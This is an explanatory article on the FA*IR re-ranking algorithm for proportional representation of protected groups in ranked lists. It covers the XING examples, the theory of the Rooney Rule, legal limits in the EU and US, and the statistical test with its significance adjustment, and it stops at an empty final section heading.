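# FA*IR and proportional representation in ranked lists

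## Ranked lists, relevance scores and protected groups

FA*IR is an algorithm that re-orders a ranked list of people so that a chosen group, such as women or people with disabilities, holds at least a set share of the places however far down the list one reads. Within that limit, it keeps the candidates as close as possible to the order of their scores. In *FA*IR*, Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017) had in mind the people search engines that recruiters use to find staff, and their opening example comes from one.

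XING is an online jobs platform with users mostly in German-speaking countries. In January 2017 the researchers searched it for "economist" and noted the gender of the first 40 people in the results. Women held one of the top 10 places (10%) and 11 of the top 40 (27%). A recruiter who stops after ten profiles may therefore conclude that female economists are rarer on the platform than a recruiter who reads all 40 would.

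In a search for "market research analyst", men were instead the group underrepresented at the top, with 20% of the top 10 and 43% of the top 40. The "copywriter" and "economist" lists had the same percentages, and each had one woman in the top 10. She was near the top of the economist list but seventh on the copywriter list, so the first six copywriters included no women.

These lists are illustrations and do not show how common the pattern was. The researchers collected results for 54 searches and used three that showed a clear difference between the top 10 and the top 40. They ran the searches without logging in and got the same results from different locations, so personalisation does not explain the difference. They had no access to XING's ranking model and assumed that gender played some part in it.

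### How a ranker makes a list

A ranker takes a candidate pool, meaning everyone who could appear in the list, gives each candidate a number called the relevance score, and sorts by that number. The FA*IR paper calls this score quality or qualification and writes it q. *Fairness in Ranking, Part I*, a 2022 survey by Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, gives a small example from university admissions. Eight applicants, labelled with letters, each have a mark from 1 to 5 for school grades, for the verbal part of the SAT (the American admissions test) and for the mathematics part. The ranker adds the three marks. Applicant b gets 4 + 5 + 5 = 14 and comes first, and applicant o gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and comes last.

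The university interviews the four applicants with the highest scores. They form a top-k list, which is the first k places of a ranking, with k = 4. Most users see only the top k places. A prefix is the first i places of a list, for any i from 1 to k, so this list has four prefixes, of one, two, three and four applicants. FA*IR sets a minimum number of protected applicants for every prefix, whereas a simpler rule would apply only to the four interviewees as a set.

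A score can also come from a model trained on the records of past students. In the same survey, one such model predicts success in science and technology subjects and another in the humanities. Applicant k comes last on the science list and first on the humanities list. Relevance always depends on the purpose of the ranking, so somebody has to choose that purpose before the ranker can sort anyone.

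In a ranked list, unlike a series of yes-or-no decisions, nobody can move up without somebody else moving down. Even if two applicants are equally suitable, one has to be placed above the other, and readers will tend to assume the higher one is better.

The top results in a search engine get most of the clicks, but this alone doesn't show how much position itself matters, since a good ranker also puts the best results there. Separating the effect of position from that of relevance requires moving results. *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* describes a test that swapped Google's top two results. Users still clicked mostly on whichever result came first, even when expert judges found the one below it more relevant.

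*Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (Demsyn-Jones, 2022) describes a similar, larger experiment at Thumbtack, an online marketplace for services such as plumbing and house cleaning. In up to half of all searches, the company randomly swapped one pair of professionals, usually two neighbours in the list. Position had a large effect of its own on how many customers got in touch. The effect fell steeply over the first few positions and was nearly flat between the 11th and the 19th. It was considerably smaller than the company's earlier estimates from unrandomised data, so part of what had looked like an effect of position was due to the quality of the professionals ranked at the top.

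These curves describe web searchers and may not fit recruiters. Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, cite research in which recruiters read further down their lists and search for longer than ordinary users, though position still affects whom they notice and select. Many corporate openings draw more than 200 applications, so few recruiters will read them all with equal care. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (2023) models a human screener who gets tired and therefore evaluates similar candidates differently depending on their place in the pile.

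### Scores, labels and NDCG

A relevance score is the ranker's output. A relevance label is a judgement that the evaluator takes as true. For example, an assessor might read a document and grade it from 0 (useless for this query) to 3 (highly relevant). If the ranker gives a high score to a document labelled 0, it has made a mistake, which the evaluator can detect only because the label is separate from the score.

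FA*IR has no such separate label for the people in its lists. It treats q as the candidate's qualification, but acknowledges that q can reflect past discrimination. If airlines give black pilots fewer chances to fly, a score based on flight hours will carry that disadvantage into the ranking. XING's own scores were not available, so FA*IR used a made-up score for the XING data, which added months of work experience to months of education and multiplied the sum by the number of times users had viewed the profile. This score tended to be somewhat higher for people near the top of XING's lists, but it did not reproduce XING's order.

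The usual way to measure how good a ranking is, given labels, is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance*, built it on two observations about search results. A highly relevant document is worth more than a marginally relevant one, and any document is worth less the further down it stands, because the user is less likely to get there. They divided each document's grade by the logarithm of its rank, since dividing by the rank itself would punish late places too harshly. The version now standard, which the FA*IR paper also uses, adds one to the rank first:

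DCG = rel₁/log₂(2) + rel₂/log₂(3) + … + relₖ/log₂(k + 1)

NDCG = DCG of the actual list ÷ DCG of the best possible order

Here relᵢ is the label of the item in place i. For three items with labels 3, 2 and 1, the best order gives 3/1 + 2/1.585 + 1/2 = 4.76. A ranker that swaps the top two gets 2/1 + 3/1.585 + 1/2 = 4.39, so its NDCG is 4.39/4.76 = 0.92. Swapping the bottom two instead gives an NDCG of 0.97. The swapped labels differ by one point in both cases, but the swap at the top lowers NDCG more.

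The FA*IR experiments compute NDCG with q in place of the label. The order by score alone, which the paper calls the colour-blind ranking because it ignores group membership, therefore gets a perfect 1 by construction, whether or not the scores are any good. For every other list, NDCG measures how closely it follows the order by score. NDCG also falls slowly as a list departs from that order. If the university puts applicant d (11 points) above applicant c (12 points), the NDCG of its first three places is still 0.995.

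NDCG also doesn't account for who the candidates are. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), a paper on hiring software, points out that a ranker can have a high average NDCG while systematically pushing one group down the list.

### Protected groups and two ideas of fairness

A protected group is one whose representation a law or an organisation's voluntary commitment is meant to secure, such as women applying for senior engineering posts. The protected group depends on the setting. In the XING searches, the researchers treated women as the protected group among economists and copywriters, and men as the protected group among market research analysts.

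Group fairness, also called statistical parity, here means that the people who receive a benefit have the same make-up as the population they come from. If half the applicants are women, half the interviews go to women. Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar treatment, so two applicants with nearly the same record end up in nearly the same place. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) gave this idea its standard form in *Fairness Through Awareness*, with a measure of how similar two people are for the task at hand. They described that measure as hypothetical, and much of the difficulty is finding one that everybody accepts.

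The eight university applicants show how the two ideas come apart. Four of them are women, but only one woman is among the four highest scores. The survey gives two ways of changing this, shown here with each applicant's score:

| Place | By score alone | Equal shares in the top 4 | Equal shares all the way down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, man, 14 | b, man, 14 | b, man, 14 |
| 2 | c, man, 12 | c, man, 12 | d, woman, 11 |
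| 3 | d, woman, 11 | d, woman, 11 | c, man, 12 |
| 4 | e, man, 10 | f, woman, 8 | f, woman, 8 |

Replacing e with f makes two of the four candidates women. If the university interviews in ranked order, it may also want balance early in the list, which requires moving d above c. (With one or three places an exact half is impossible, so "equal" means as close to half as possible.) Either way, e, with 10 points, loses an interview to f, with 8. This improves the list by the standard of group fairness, but e has grounds to object under individual fairness if the score is the right measure of similarity.

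*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) makes the general point that when a model's outputs differ between groups, the only way to make them independent of group membership afterwards is to adjust them using group membership, which introduces inconsistencies between individuals. The argument is sound, but how much it should worry the university depends on whether e's two extra points reflect ability or, for instance, better preparation for the test.

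A ranking can push a group down even if its formula leaves out gender and race, because other variables, such as education and income, often correlate with group membership and can stand in for it. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) counts this among the important early results of the field.

### Where FA*IR intervenes, and where it came from

A designer who wants a fairer ranking can change the training data (pre-processing), the training method (in-processing) or the finished list (post-processing, or re-ranking). FA*IR is a re-ranking method that uses the candidates' scores, their group membership and a target proportion p, the minimum share of places for the protected group. It works without access to the ranker that produced the scores, which is useful when the ranker is a trade secret, as XING's is.

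Another advantage of re-ranking, according to Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, is that it can guarantee the protected group its share of the list that users see. A model trained under a fairness requirement may still miss the target on new candidates. However, according to the survey, re-ranking may be open to legal challenge because it intervenes at the moment of decision. It also cannot establish whether the original order was unjust. The FA*IR paper leaves that judgement to the user, who is supposed to know that the outcome rests on unreasonable grounds and to set p accordingly.

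The method grew out of *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs* (Yang and Stoyanovich, 2016), which compared a protected group's share of the top 10, the top 20 and so on with its share of the whole list. The paper used the logarithm from NDCG to give earlier cut-offs more weight. It proposed three such measures, each running from 0 (fair) to 1 (unfair), but they did not always agree. For a ranking of nearly 7,000 criminal defendants by number of prior arrests, with race as the protected attribute, one measure gave 0.23 and another 0.04. Cut-offs at every tenth place are also rather coarse. XING's lists of economists and copywriters look identical at the top-10 cut-off, although the only woman in the top 10 is near the top of one list and in seventh place in the other.

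Zehlike and her co-authors presented FA*IR at CIKM, a computer science conference, in Singapore in November 2017. They checked every position in a ranking instead of every tenth, and used the same criterion to build and judge lists. For calibration, they adopted a procedure from the 2016 paper that generates fair rankings by something like repeated coin tosses, and based their statistical test on it.

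Other researchers soon used the test. *A Nutritional Label for Rankings* (2018) describes a tool that summarises a ranking for its readers, with FA*IR as one of its three fairness checks. Later work went well beyond counting how many members of each group appear in a ranking. In *hyperFA*IR*, Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) sort the measures into four families: group shares in successive prefixes, the distribution of visibility, comparisons between pairs of candidates, and tests against a random model of a fair ranking. They place their own work, which adapts the FA*IR approach to small candidate pools, in the last family.

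## What proportional representation in the top places is for

The argument for a rule like FA*IR starts from a definition of bias that Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published in 1996. On their definition, a computer system is biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people, and it discriminates unfairly if it denies them a good on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. Zehlike and colleagues apply this to ranked lists. Spelled out, their argument has four premises:

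1. A place near the top of a list is a good for the person who holds it.
2. The ranker systematically places members of one group lower.
3. Its grounds for doing so are unreasonable.
4. Guaranteeing the group a minimum share of the top places is a fitting remedy.

There are other reasons to want a mixed list. A university may want a varied student body, whether or not anyone has been unfair to the applicants. But the case for FA*IR as a correction of bias depends on all four premises, and people can reasonably dispute each of them.

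### The four premises

A top place is valuable only if it leads to something else, such as an interview. Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022), in *Fair ranking*, argue that researchers too often treat position as the benefit itself. If employers discriminate among candidates they have already looked at, moving a candidate up the list may do little for her. A top place is also worth nothing to a job seeker once the employer has filled the vacancy. Position still matters, because recruiters cannot choose someone they never see, and a small difference in score can become a large difference in attention. Early attention can also compound, because clicks raise an item's estimated relevance and therefore its place in later lists. A top place therefore gives a candidate a chance at a benefit, and how good that chance is depends on whether more representative lists change whom recruiters finally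 choose.

A single list is not enough evidence that a ranker systematically places one group lower. A top 10 can contain few women by chance or because the pool contains few women, and the XING researchers picked three searches that looked unbalanced. FA*IR's statistical test accounts for chance by rejecting a list only if such a shortage would be unlikely if each place went to a protected candidate with probability p.

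The test does not deal with causes. For those, Zehlike and colleagues rely on the fact that a ranker applies the same model to every search, so any effect of group membership on the scores will recur. In their survey, Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich describe one way such an effect can arise. A designer trains a model on a small sample of applicants in which the men happen to outrank the women. The model learns to use sex as a predictor and then ranks a man above a woman whose true score is higher. An auditor would need results from many searches, or access to the model, to show that this has happened on a real platform.

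Most of the disagreement is about whether the grounds are unreasonable, and FA*IR cannot help with that because its inputs contain no information about it. Suppose two employers each rank 100 applicants by a test, and the two sets of scores and group labels are identical. One test measures ability to do the job well, while the other mostly rewards expensive coaching. With the same settings, FA*IR will produce the same list for both employers. Zehlike and colleagues therefore leave it to the user to determine whether the grounds are unreasonable.

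The user often won't know whether a gap in scores reflects a real difference in qualifications. In 2015 the average SAT mathematics score was 428 for black test-takers, 457 for Latinos, 534 for whites and 598 for Asians, according to figures quoted by Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich. Many people attribute the gap to racial and class inequalities early in life. Even if they are right, the test might understate what black students can do at university, or it might accurately record a difference in preparation that unequal schooling produced. The FA*IR paper accepts that qualifications can differ between groups for legitimate reasons. Later performance can sometimes settle the question. At one Chilean engineering school, students from the protected group did better in their first year than other students with the same admission score. Without evidence of this kind, a user can only guess at p.

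Even if the grounds are unreasonable, a minimum share may be the wrong remedy, because it leaves the biased score in use and helps the protected candidates with the highest scores, who may be the ones the bias harmed least. It also takes places from particular people who did nothing wrong. If it brings in weaker candidates, it may reinforce the stereotypes it was meant to counter.

The best defence is partly practical, because a recruiter can't retrain XING's ranker but can re-order its output. FA*IR also keeps each group in order of score, and its utility measures show which individuals end up below a less qualified candidate, so the loss is at least visible. But as Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich point out, a very high p makes sense only if the scores are extremely wrong about the protected group, and in that case it may be better to discard the ranking than to repair it.

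### Scores at face value, or distorted scores

Whether the people who lose places have a good complaint depends on whether the scores were right. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich describe the possible answers using a framework from the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler and colleagues. It separates the qualities that matter, such as intelligence and grit, from the measurements the ranker sees instead, such as test scores and school grades.

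Friedler and colleagues describe two extreme worldviews about how measurements relate to the underlying qualities. In the first, "what you see is what you get", the measurements are close to the truth, so a gap in scores between two groups reflects a real gap. In the second, "we are all equal", any such gap comes from faulty or biased measurement. Nobody can observe the qualities directly, so a designer cannot tell from the data alone which worldview is correct and has to assume one.

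This assumption changes who deserves an interview among the eight university applicants. The four men average 10.5 points and the four women 7.5. If scores are accurate, interviewing f (a woman with 8 points) instead of e (a man with 10) means choosing the weaker applicant. If the whole gap is measurement error, each woman's score is 3 points too low, so f really has 11 points and deserves the place. Adding 3 points to every woman's score puts b and d joint first with 14, followed by c with 12 and f with 11. This is the list with equal shares all the way down, so on the second worldview that list ranks the applicants by true merit.

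A minimum share therefore fits "we are all equal" much better than "what you see is what you get". *Fairness in Ranking* (Stoyanovich, Zehlike and Yang, 2023), a tutorial based on the survey, makes the more general point that methods that define fairness without using the scores tend towards "we are all equal". FA*IR is one of them, since its fairness condition only counts protected candidates. A user who trusts the scores can set p low so that the rule rarely changes anything, but the survey treats this as a side effect of the method.

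There is also a position between the two. The black pilots with fewer flight hours may really have less practice, in which case the hours accurately measure an unjust difference. A minimum share would then not correct any measurement error, but one could still defend it as a way to improve people's prospects. The survey calls this a substantive view of equal opportunity, as opposed to a formal view, which requires only that the best-qualified candidate on the day should win.

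One substantive view, luck egalitarianism, aims to stop unchosen circumstances from deciding who gets ahead. A ranker can apply it by comparing people only with others in the same group and taking the best from each, which is close to how FA*IR works. Someone who defends a minimum share on these grounds has to accept that the people chosen may perform somewhat worse at first, while someone who defends it because they think the scores are distorted can hope that those people will perform better.

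### When a reserved place raises quality

In *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) worked out when reserving a place for an underrated group improves the true quality of the people chosen. They studied the Rooney Rule, which the National Football League in the US adopted in 2002. It requires a team looking for a head coach to interview at least one minority candidate. Amazon, Microsoft and other companies later adopted versions of the rule, and in 2020 the league raised the minimum to two (*The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias*, 2020).

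In the model, a committee picks a few finalists from a large field, with r minority applicants for every majority applicant (r is at most 1). Each applicant has a true potential, which for an executive might be the revenue they will bring in. Potentials in both groups come from the same power law, in which an applicant has a potential of at least t with probability t^−(1+δ). Most applicants are ordinary and a few are exceptional, and the exceptional ones stand out more when δ is smaller.

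The committee judges majority applicants correctly but divides the potential of every minority applicant by a bias factor β, which is greater than 1. It then picks the applicants who look best as finalists. If all the finalists come from the majority, the Rooney Rule makes the committee replace the lowest-ranked one with the best minority applicant. Kleinberg and Raghavan ask whether, on average, this raises or lowers the finalists' total true potential.

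The simplest case is a committee so biased that it ranks every majority applicant above every minority applicant. With two finalists and a large field, the rule raises expected quality exactly when

r > (δ/(1 + δ))^(1 + δ)

For δ = 1 the right-hand side is 1/4. With 100 majority applicants, the best has an expected potential of about 17.7 and the second best about 8.9, a total of 26.6. With 36 minority applicants, the best of them has about 10.7, so the rule raises the total to 28.4. With only 16, the best of them has about 7.1, so the rule lowers the total to 24.9. The rule can help because, when a few people are far better than the rest, the best person in a small group is often better than the second best in a large one.

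With a milder bias the calculation changes, because the committee's decision carries some information. A minority applicant it has passed over may really be weaker. For δ = 1 and two finalists, Kleinberg and Raghavan's general condition simplifies to

2√r × [(1 + c)^1.5 − c^1.5 − 1.5√c] > 1, where c = r/β²

When the rule changes the list, the left-hand side is the average potential of the person added divided by that of the person removed. Suppose there are half as many minority applicants as majority applicants (r = 0.5). If the committee sees only half of the minority applicants' potential (β = 2), the ratio is 0.875, so the rule makes the finalists worse on average. If it sees only a quarter (β = 4), the ratio is 1.10 and the rule makes them better on average, though the person added is the better candidate in only about 53% of the lists it changes.

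The same formula gives the smallest bias at which the rule starts to help:

| Minority applicants per 100 majority applicants | Bias factor above which the rule raises expected quality |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.85 |
| 50 | 2.86 |
| 30 | 8.9 |
| 25 or fewer | the rule never helps |

These thresholds are demanding, especially for a small minority, though they depend on the setting. If the rule helps with a given number of finalists, it also helps with one more. If potential has an upper limit and the groups are the same size, the rule helps in any sufficiently large field, even when the bias is fairly slight. With r = 0.3 and β = 10, the rule helps at δ = 1 but hurts at δ = 0.5, where applicants are further apart in potential, so the bias changes their order less often.

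An employer could in principle estimate β from its own hiring record. Without bias, a firm that hired one person a year for 20 years, with r = 0.5 and δ = 1 throughout, would have hired about seven minority candidates. If it hired two, Kleinberg and Raghavan's method puts β at about 2.1, too low for the rule to help with two finalists. If it hired only one, the estimate is about 3.1 and the rule does help. A difference of one hire in 20 years can therefore reverse the conclusion. The method also attributes the whole shortfall to bias, because the model assumes that both groups have the same distribution of potential.

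This assumption is the "we are all equal" worldview in mathematical form. Kleinberg and Raghavan defend it by saying that in many settings the true differences between groups seem small compared with the effects of bias, and that equal groups are the natural case to study first. A critic who thinks the groups differ in a particular field will not find the result persuasive there, but it refutes the claim that a reserved place must lower quality.

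FA*IR reserves several places, at every depth of the list, where the original Rooney Rule reserves one. Later research moved in this direction. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich report a result by Elisa Celis and colleagues that suitable minimum shares can lead to the best possible true quality, whatever the distribution of true quality and the level of bias. The experiments were narrower than the theory and used only one attribute, which divided people into two groups. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) extends the model to people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group. FA*IR's own measures could not detect such an improvement in true quality because they rely on the score, so placing an underrated candidate higher always counts as a loss or, at best, as neutral.

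### Where the target proportion comes from

A user who accepts the whole argument still has to choose p. Zehlike and colleagues say it comes from a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment, but in most of their experiments they set it to a multiple of 0.1 near the protected group's share of the dataset. For example, people under 35 made up 54.8% of a German credit dataset, so they set p to 0.6.

An invented case shows how much the choice matters. An engineering firm searches a jobs platform and finds 200 people, 60 of them women. Only 80 of the 200 hold the licence that the job requires, and 16 of those are women. Women make up half of the region's working-age population. The law sets a quota of 40% women, and the firm's own goal is 35%.

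| Source of p | p | Women in a top 10 at exactly that share | Fewest women FA*IR's test accepts in a top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 0.50 | 5 | 3 |
| Legal quota | 0.40 | 4 | 2 |
| Voluntary goal | 0.35 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Share of the candidate pool | 0.30 | 3 | 1 |
| Share of the qualified | 0.20 | 2 | 0 |

The last column is lower because the test allows for shortfalls that could easily arise by chance. It uses a significance level of 0.1, without the adjustment FA*IR makes for testing many prefixes.

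Each source reflects a view about where the unfairness arises. Using the share of the population treats the barriers that keep women out of engineering as something this list should correct, although the firm may have had no part in them. It can also use up the qualified women, since at exactly 50% the 16 who are licensed run out after 32 places. Using the share of the candidate pool means accepting who is on the platform and assuming that the women there are as suitable as the men. Using the share of the qualified also means accepting the licence as a fair requirement and correcting only the order of the people who hold it. A quota or a voluntary goal may be a political compromise that doesn't match any of these shares.

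The FA*IR paper gives two real examples, both as they stood in 2017. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had set a goal for people with disabilities to make up 12% of workers in federal agencies. This is a goal for a workforce, and a recruiter who applies it to a shortlist assumes that shortlisted people with disabilities are as likely to be hired as anyone else on the list. The 12% goal is also too low to have much effect near the top of a list. With p = 0.12 and the same significance level, FA*IR's test accepts a list with no disabled candidates in the first 18 places.

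The other example is Spain, where at least 40% of the candidates in larger voting districts had to be women. This example fits ranked lists unusually well because, in elections with closed party lists, the candidates at the top take the seats. Spain has since gone further: Organic Law 2/2024 requires parties to alternate women and men down the list.

### What the law allows

Some ways of reaching a lawful target are unlawful. In the EU, Article 157(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets member states give specific advantages at work to the underrepresented sex. The Court of Justice has allowed more preference for women in interviews than in appointments. In *Badeck* (2000), it accepted a German rule that guaranteed interviews to qualified women in fields where women were underrepresented. In *Abrahamsson*, also in 2000, it rejected a Swedish rule that could give a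 university post to a sufficiently qualified woman ahead of a better-qualified man.

Using FA*IR to choose interviewees is easier to defend than using it to hire straight from the top of the list. The EU's 2022 directive on company boards also limits preference. It set large listed companies a target of 40% of non-executive seats, or 33% of all board seats, for the underrepresented sex by 30 June 2026, but it gives preference only to equally qualified candidates.

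US law is stricter about race and sex. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to alter employment test results because of race or sex, which might well cover re-ordering a list of test scores. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) as a warning for re-ranking methods. The Supreme Court ruled there against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion exam because they differed by race. The court had earlier allowed some voluntary plans to correct marked imbalances in a workforce, but in 2023 it ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

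In January 2025, Executive Order 14173 revoked a 1965 order that had required federal contractors to take affirmative action. In June, the Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that members of a majority group need no extra evidence to bring a discrimination claim. A man whom FA*IR moves below a lower-scoring woman could therefore sue under the same standard as she could. US disability law, however, does not allow people to claim discrimination for not being disabled, so a goal like the 12% one is legally safer than a similar goal for race or sex.

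## The statistical test for fair representation in a ranked list

Suppose a recruiter has a target of 40% women, and a search lists no women in the first four places. FA*IR uses a standard statistical test to decide whether the shortage is too large to be due to chance.

### The fair representation condition

The test compares the list with a series of coin tosses. Imagine a coin that lands on "protected" with probability p, and toss it once for each of the first k places. The number of protected candidates then follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of getting x or fewer of them is

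F(x; k, p) = sum, for j from 0 to x, of C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j)

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j places out of k. Zehlike and colleagues count a group of k candidates, x of them protected, as fairly representing the protected group if

F(x; k, p) > α

Here α is the significance level, which they set to 0.1 in their experiments. A list fails if the coin would produce so few protected candidates at most 10% of the time. Raising α makes the test stricter, because milder shortages then count as too large. (A later version of the method uses a die instead of a coin, so that it can handle several groups.)

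For p = 0.4, the chance of no protected candidates in the first four places is 0.6⁴ = 0.130, which is above 0.1, so the recruiter's list passes. For the first five places, the chance is 0.6⁵ = 0.078, so the list fails. The test therefore requires at least one protected candidate in the first five.

The test requires a second protected candidate when the chance of getting at most one in the first i places is too low. That chance is 0.6^i + i × 0.4 × 0.6^(i − 1). For eight places it is 0.017 + 0.090 = 0.106, so a list with one protected candidate still passes. For nine it is 0.010 + 0.060 = 0.071, so the list needs two by place 9.

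Ranked group fairness is the same condition applied to every prefix of the list, from the first place alone to all k places. A ranking satisfies it only if every prefix passes. Since the minimum counts depend only on p, α and the place, a computer can work them out once and store them. For α = 0.1, and before any adjustment for running many tests, these are the places by which the first four protected candidates must have appeared:

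| p | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 38 | 52 | 65 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

At p = 0.4, XING's list of copywriters fails at place 5 because the first six are all men. The list of economists has a woman near the top but fails at place 9 because it doesn't yet have a second. The list of market research analysts, with two men in the top 10, passes at p = 0.4 but fails at p = 0.5.

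The same list can pass the test at one value of p and fail at another. *FairSearch* (Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues, 2019) describes an open-source add-on that brings FA*IR to the search engine Elasticsearch, using the economists as its example. At p = 0.3, the top 10 needs only one woman and passes. At p = 0.5, it needs one by place 4, two by place 7 and three by place 9, so the software would re-order it.

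### What the test lets through

The minimum counts are well below the target. With p = 0.5, the test requires only 3 protected candidates in the first 10. With p = 0.1, it requires none until place 22. In their survey, Zehlike and colleagues give an example of a model that ranks four male university applicants above four female ones. This list passes at p = 0.4, although a university that admitted the first four would admit no women.

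A list that passes is therefore not necessarily proportional. The test has only failed to find a statistically significant shortfall.

The test allows this tolerance mainly because even a fair process can miss its target by chance. If a coin with p = 0.5 decides each place, the first 10 places will have fewer than 5 protected candidates 38% of the time. A rule with no tolerance would reject all those lists at place 10, and others at earlier places. Zehlike and colleagues also point to legitimate differences in qualifications between groups, but those are a reason to choose a lower p. If a user has already lowered p to account for such differences, the test allows for them a second time.

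A more serious problem is that a ranker can pass the test every time while always placing fewer protected candidates than the coin would on average. Over many lists, a coin with p = 0.5 puts an average of 5 protected candidates in the top 10, with some lists above 5 and some below. A ranker that always puts exactly 3 there, at places 4, 7 and 9, still passes. Over 54 searches, the number the XING researchers collected, it would place 162 protected candidates in the top 10, where the coin would average 270. That is more than nine standard deviations too few, so chance is not a believable explanation. A test that looks at one list at a time can't detect this, even though the definition of bias behind FA*IR concerns systematic disadvantage.

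Short lists also contain little evidence. Suppose the target is 0.5 but a ranker gives each place to a protected candidate with probability 0.3. The test in the table above rejects only about 51% of this ranker's top 10s, even though the ranker is clearly biased.

Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation*, object that the method treats all orders the same once each prefix has its minimum. A list with women in places 1, 2 and 3 satisfies the table for p = 0.5 through place 11, and so does a list with women in places 4, 7 and 9, although readers will pay more attention to the women in the first list.

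The measure of fairness that Zehlike and colleagues derive from the test, the highest α at which a list still passes, has the same insensitivity. At p = 0.4, the top 10s for economists and copywriters get the same value because the least likely prefix in both lists is the full ten with one woman (probability 0.0464). The first six copywriters include no woman, but that prefix is very slightly more likely (0.0467), so the woman's low position in that list doesn't affect the measure.

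A user who finds the test too lenient could raise α. At α = 0.5 and p = 0.5, the same formula would require 5 protected candidates in the first 10. The tolerance would largely disappear, and most fair lists would fail at some position. How bad this is depends on the harm done by a false alarm, which makes some non-protected candidates lose places without good reason. A missed shortage, on the other hand, leaves some protected candidates too low. Scientific convention puts the burden of proof on whoever claims an effect, but it is not obvious that a recruiter should follow that convention. Although α looks like a technical setting, in practice it is as much a policy choice as p.

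### Many tests on one list

A fair list checked at 100 prefixes has 100 chances to fail. If each check has a false-alarm rate of up to 10%, the rate for the whole list will be higher. Calculating how much higher first requires a definition of a fair list.

Zehlike and colleagues use the ranking generator from Yang and Stoyanovich. It puts protected and non-protected candidates in separate queues, each ordered by score. It then fills each place in the ranking with the next protected candidate with probability p, and otherwise with the next non-protected one. When one queue runs out, the generator adds the rest of the other. The scores therefore don't affect how the two groups are mixed.

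An algorithm called AdjustSignificance calculates how often the test would reject lists made in this way. Checking every possible list would take too long, since 100 places allow 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of group membership. But the number of protected candidates can never fall as one reads down a list, so a list can only start to fail where the minimum rises. For p = 0.5 and 12 places, the minimum rises at places 4, 7, 9 and 12, which end blocks of 4, 3, 2 and 3 places.

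The algorithm starts with the first block. Four tosses give no protected candidates with probability 1/16, and those lists fail. It keeps the probabilities of having one, two, three or four and moves on to the next block. There the lists that fail are those with one protected candidate in the first block (probability 4/16) and none in the next three places (1/8), which together make 1/32. It continues in this way to the end of the list:

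| Places | Protected candidates needed by the end of the block | Fair lists that first fail here | Total rejected so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 5–7 | 2 | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| 8–9 | 3 | 3.5% | 12.9% |
| 10–12 | 4 | 1.7% | 14.6% |

Even with 12 places, the test rejects 14.6% of fair lists instead of the intended 10%. Using a stricter level at each prefix, the adjusted significance α_c, corrects this. To find α_c, one repeats the calculation with different values until the overall rejection rate for fair lists is close to α. This is needed only once for each combination of k, p and α, because the calculation doesn't depend on the candidates' scores. Zehlike and colleagues generated 10,000 random lists for each of several settings and found rejection rates that closely matched the calculation.

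There is a simpler textbook adjustment, Šidák's correction, which sets α_c = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k). For k = 100 and α = 0.1 this gives about 0.001. AdjustSignificance gives 0.0207 for p = 0.5, some 20 times as much. Šidák's formula is exact for independent tests, but prefixes of one list overlap almost completely. The first 51 places contain the first 50, so a list that passes at place 50 will very probably pass at place 51 as well. A hundred overlapping tests produce far fewer false alarms than a hundred separate ones, and Šidák's correction therefore overcompensates. The difference has a large effect on the minimum counts for p = 0.5:

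| Level used at each prefix | Minimum in the first 10 | Minimum in the first 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (no adjustment) | 3 | 44 |
| 0.0207 (AdjustSignificance) | 2 | 40 |
| 0.001 (Šidák) | 1 | 35 |

The adjustment makes fair lists less likely to fail by chance, but it also makes the test more lenient, most noticeably at the top. With k = 100 and p = 0.5, the first five places can all go to men. With k = 1,000, the adjusted level falls to 0.0096, and the minimum number of women in the first 10 drops from two to one. The same first ten people can therefore fail in a list of 100 and pass in a list of 1,000. A user who wants a firm guarantee near the top should set k to the depth that readers actually reach, not to the length of the whole list.

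With the original adjustment, Zehlike and colleagues could find no α_c that gave the required 10% rejection rate for some short lists with a low p. This affected lists of 40 places when p was 0.4 or below, and lists of 100 when p was 0.2 or below. It happens because the minimum counts are whole numbers, so lowering α_c changes nothing until one of the counts drops, and then the rejection rate jumps. In the 12-place example, the nearest achievable rates are 11.1% and 7.5%.

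Zehlike, Sühr and Castillo (2020), in *A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA*IR with Two Protected Groups*, corrected this by searching among the possible tables of minimum counts. Lowering α_c never raises any count, so the tables can be ordered from strict to lenient by the sum of their counts. A binary search then narrows the range to neighbouring tables and picks the one with a rejection rate closest to α. For 12 places and p = 0.5, the chosen table has a rejection rate of 11.1% and requires one protected candidate by place 4, two by place 7 and three by place 10. Even with this correction, a short list can still have a false-alarm rate somewhat above or below the one the user chose.

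### Finite pools and hyperFA*IR

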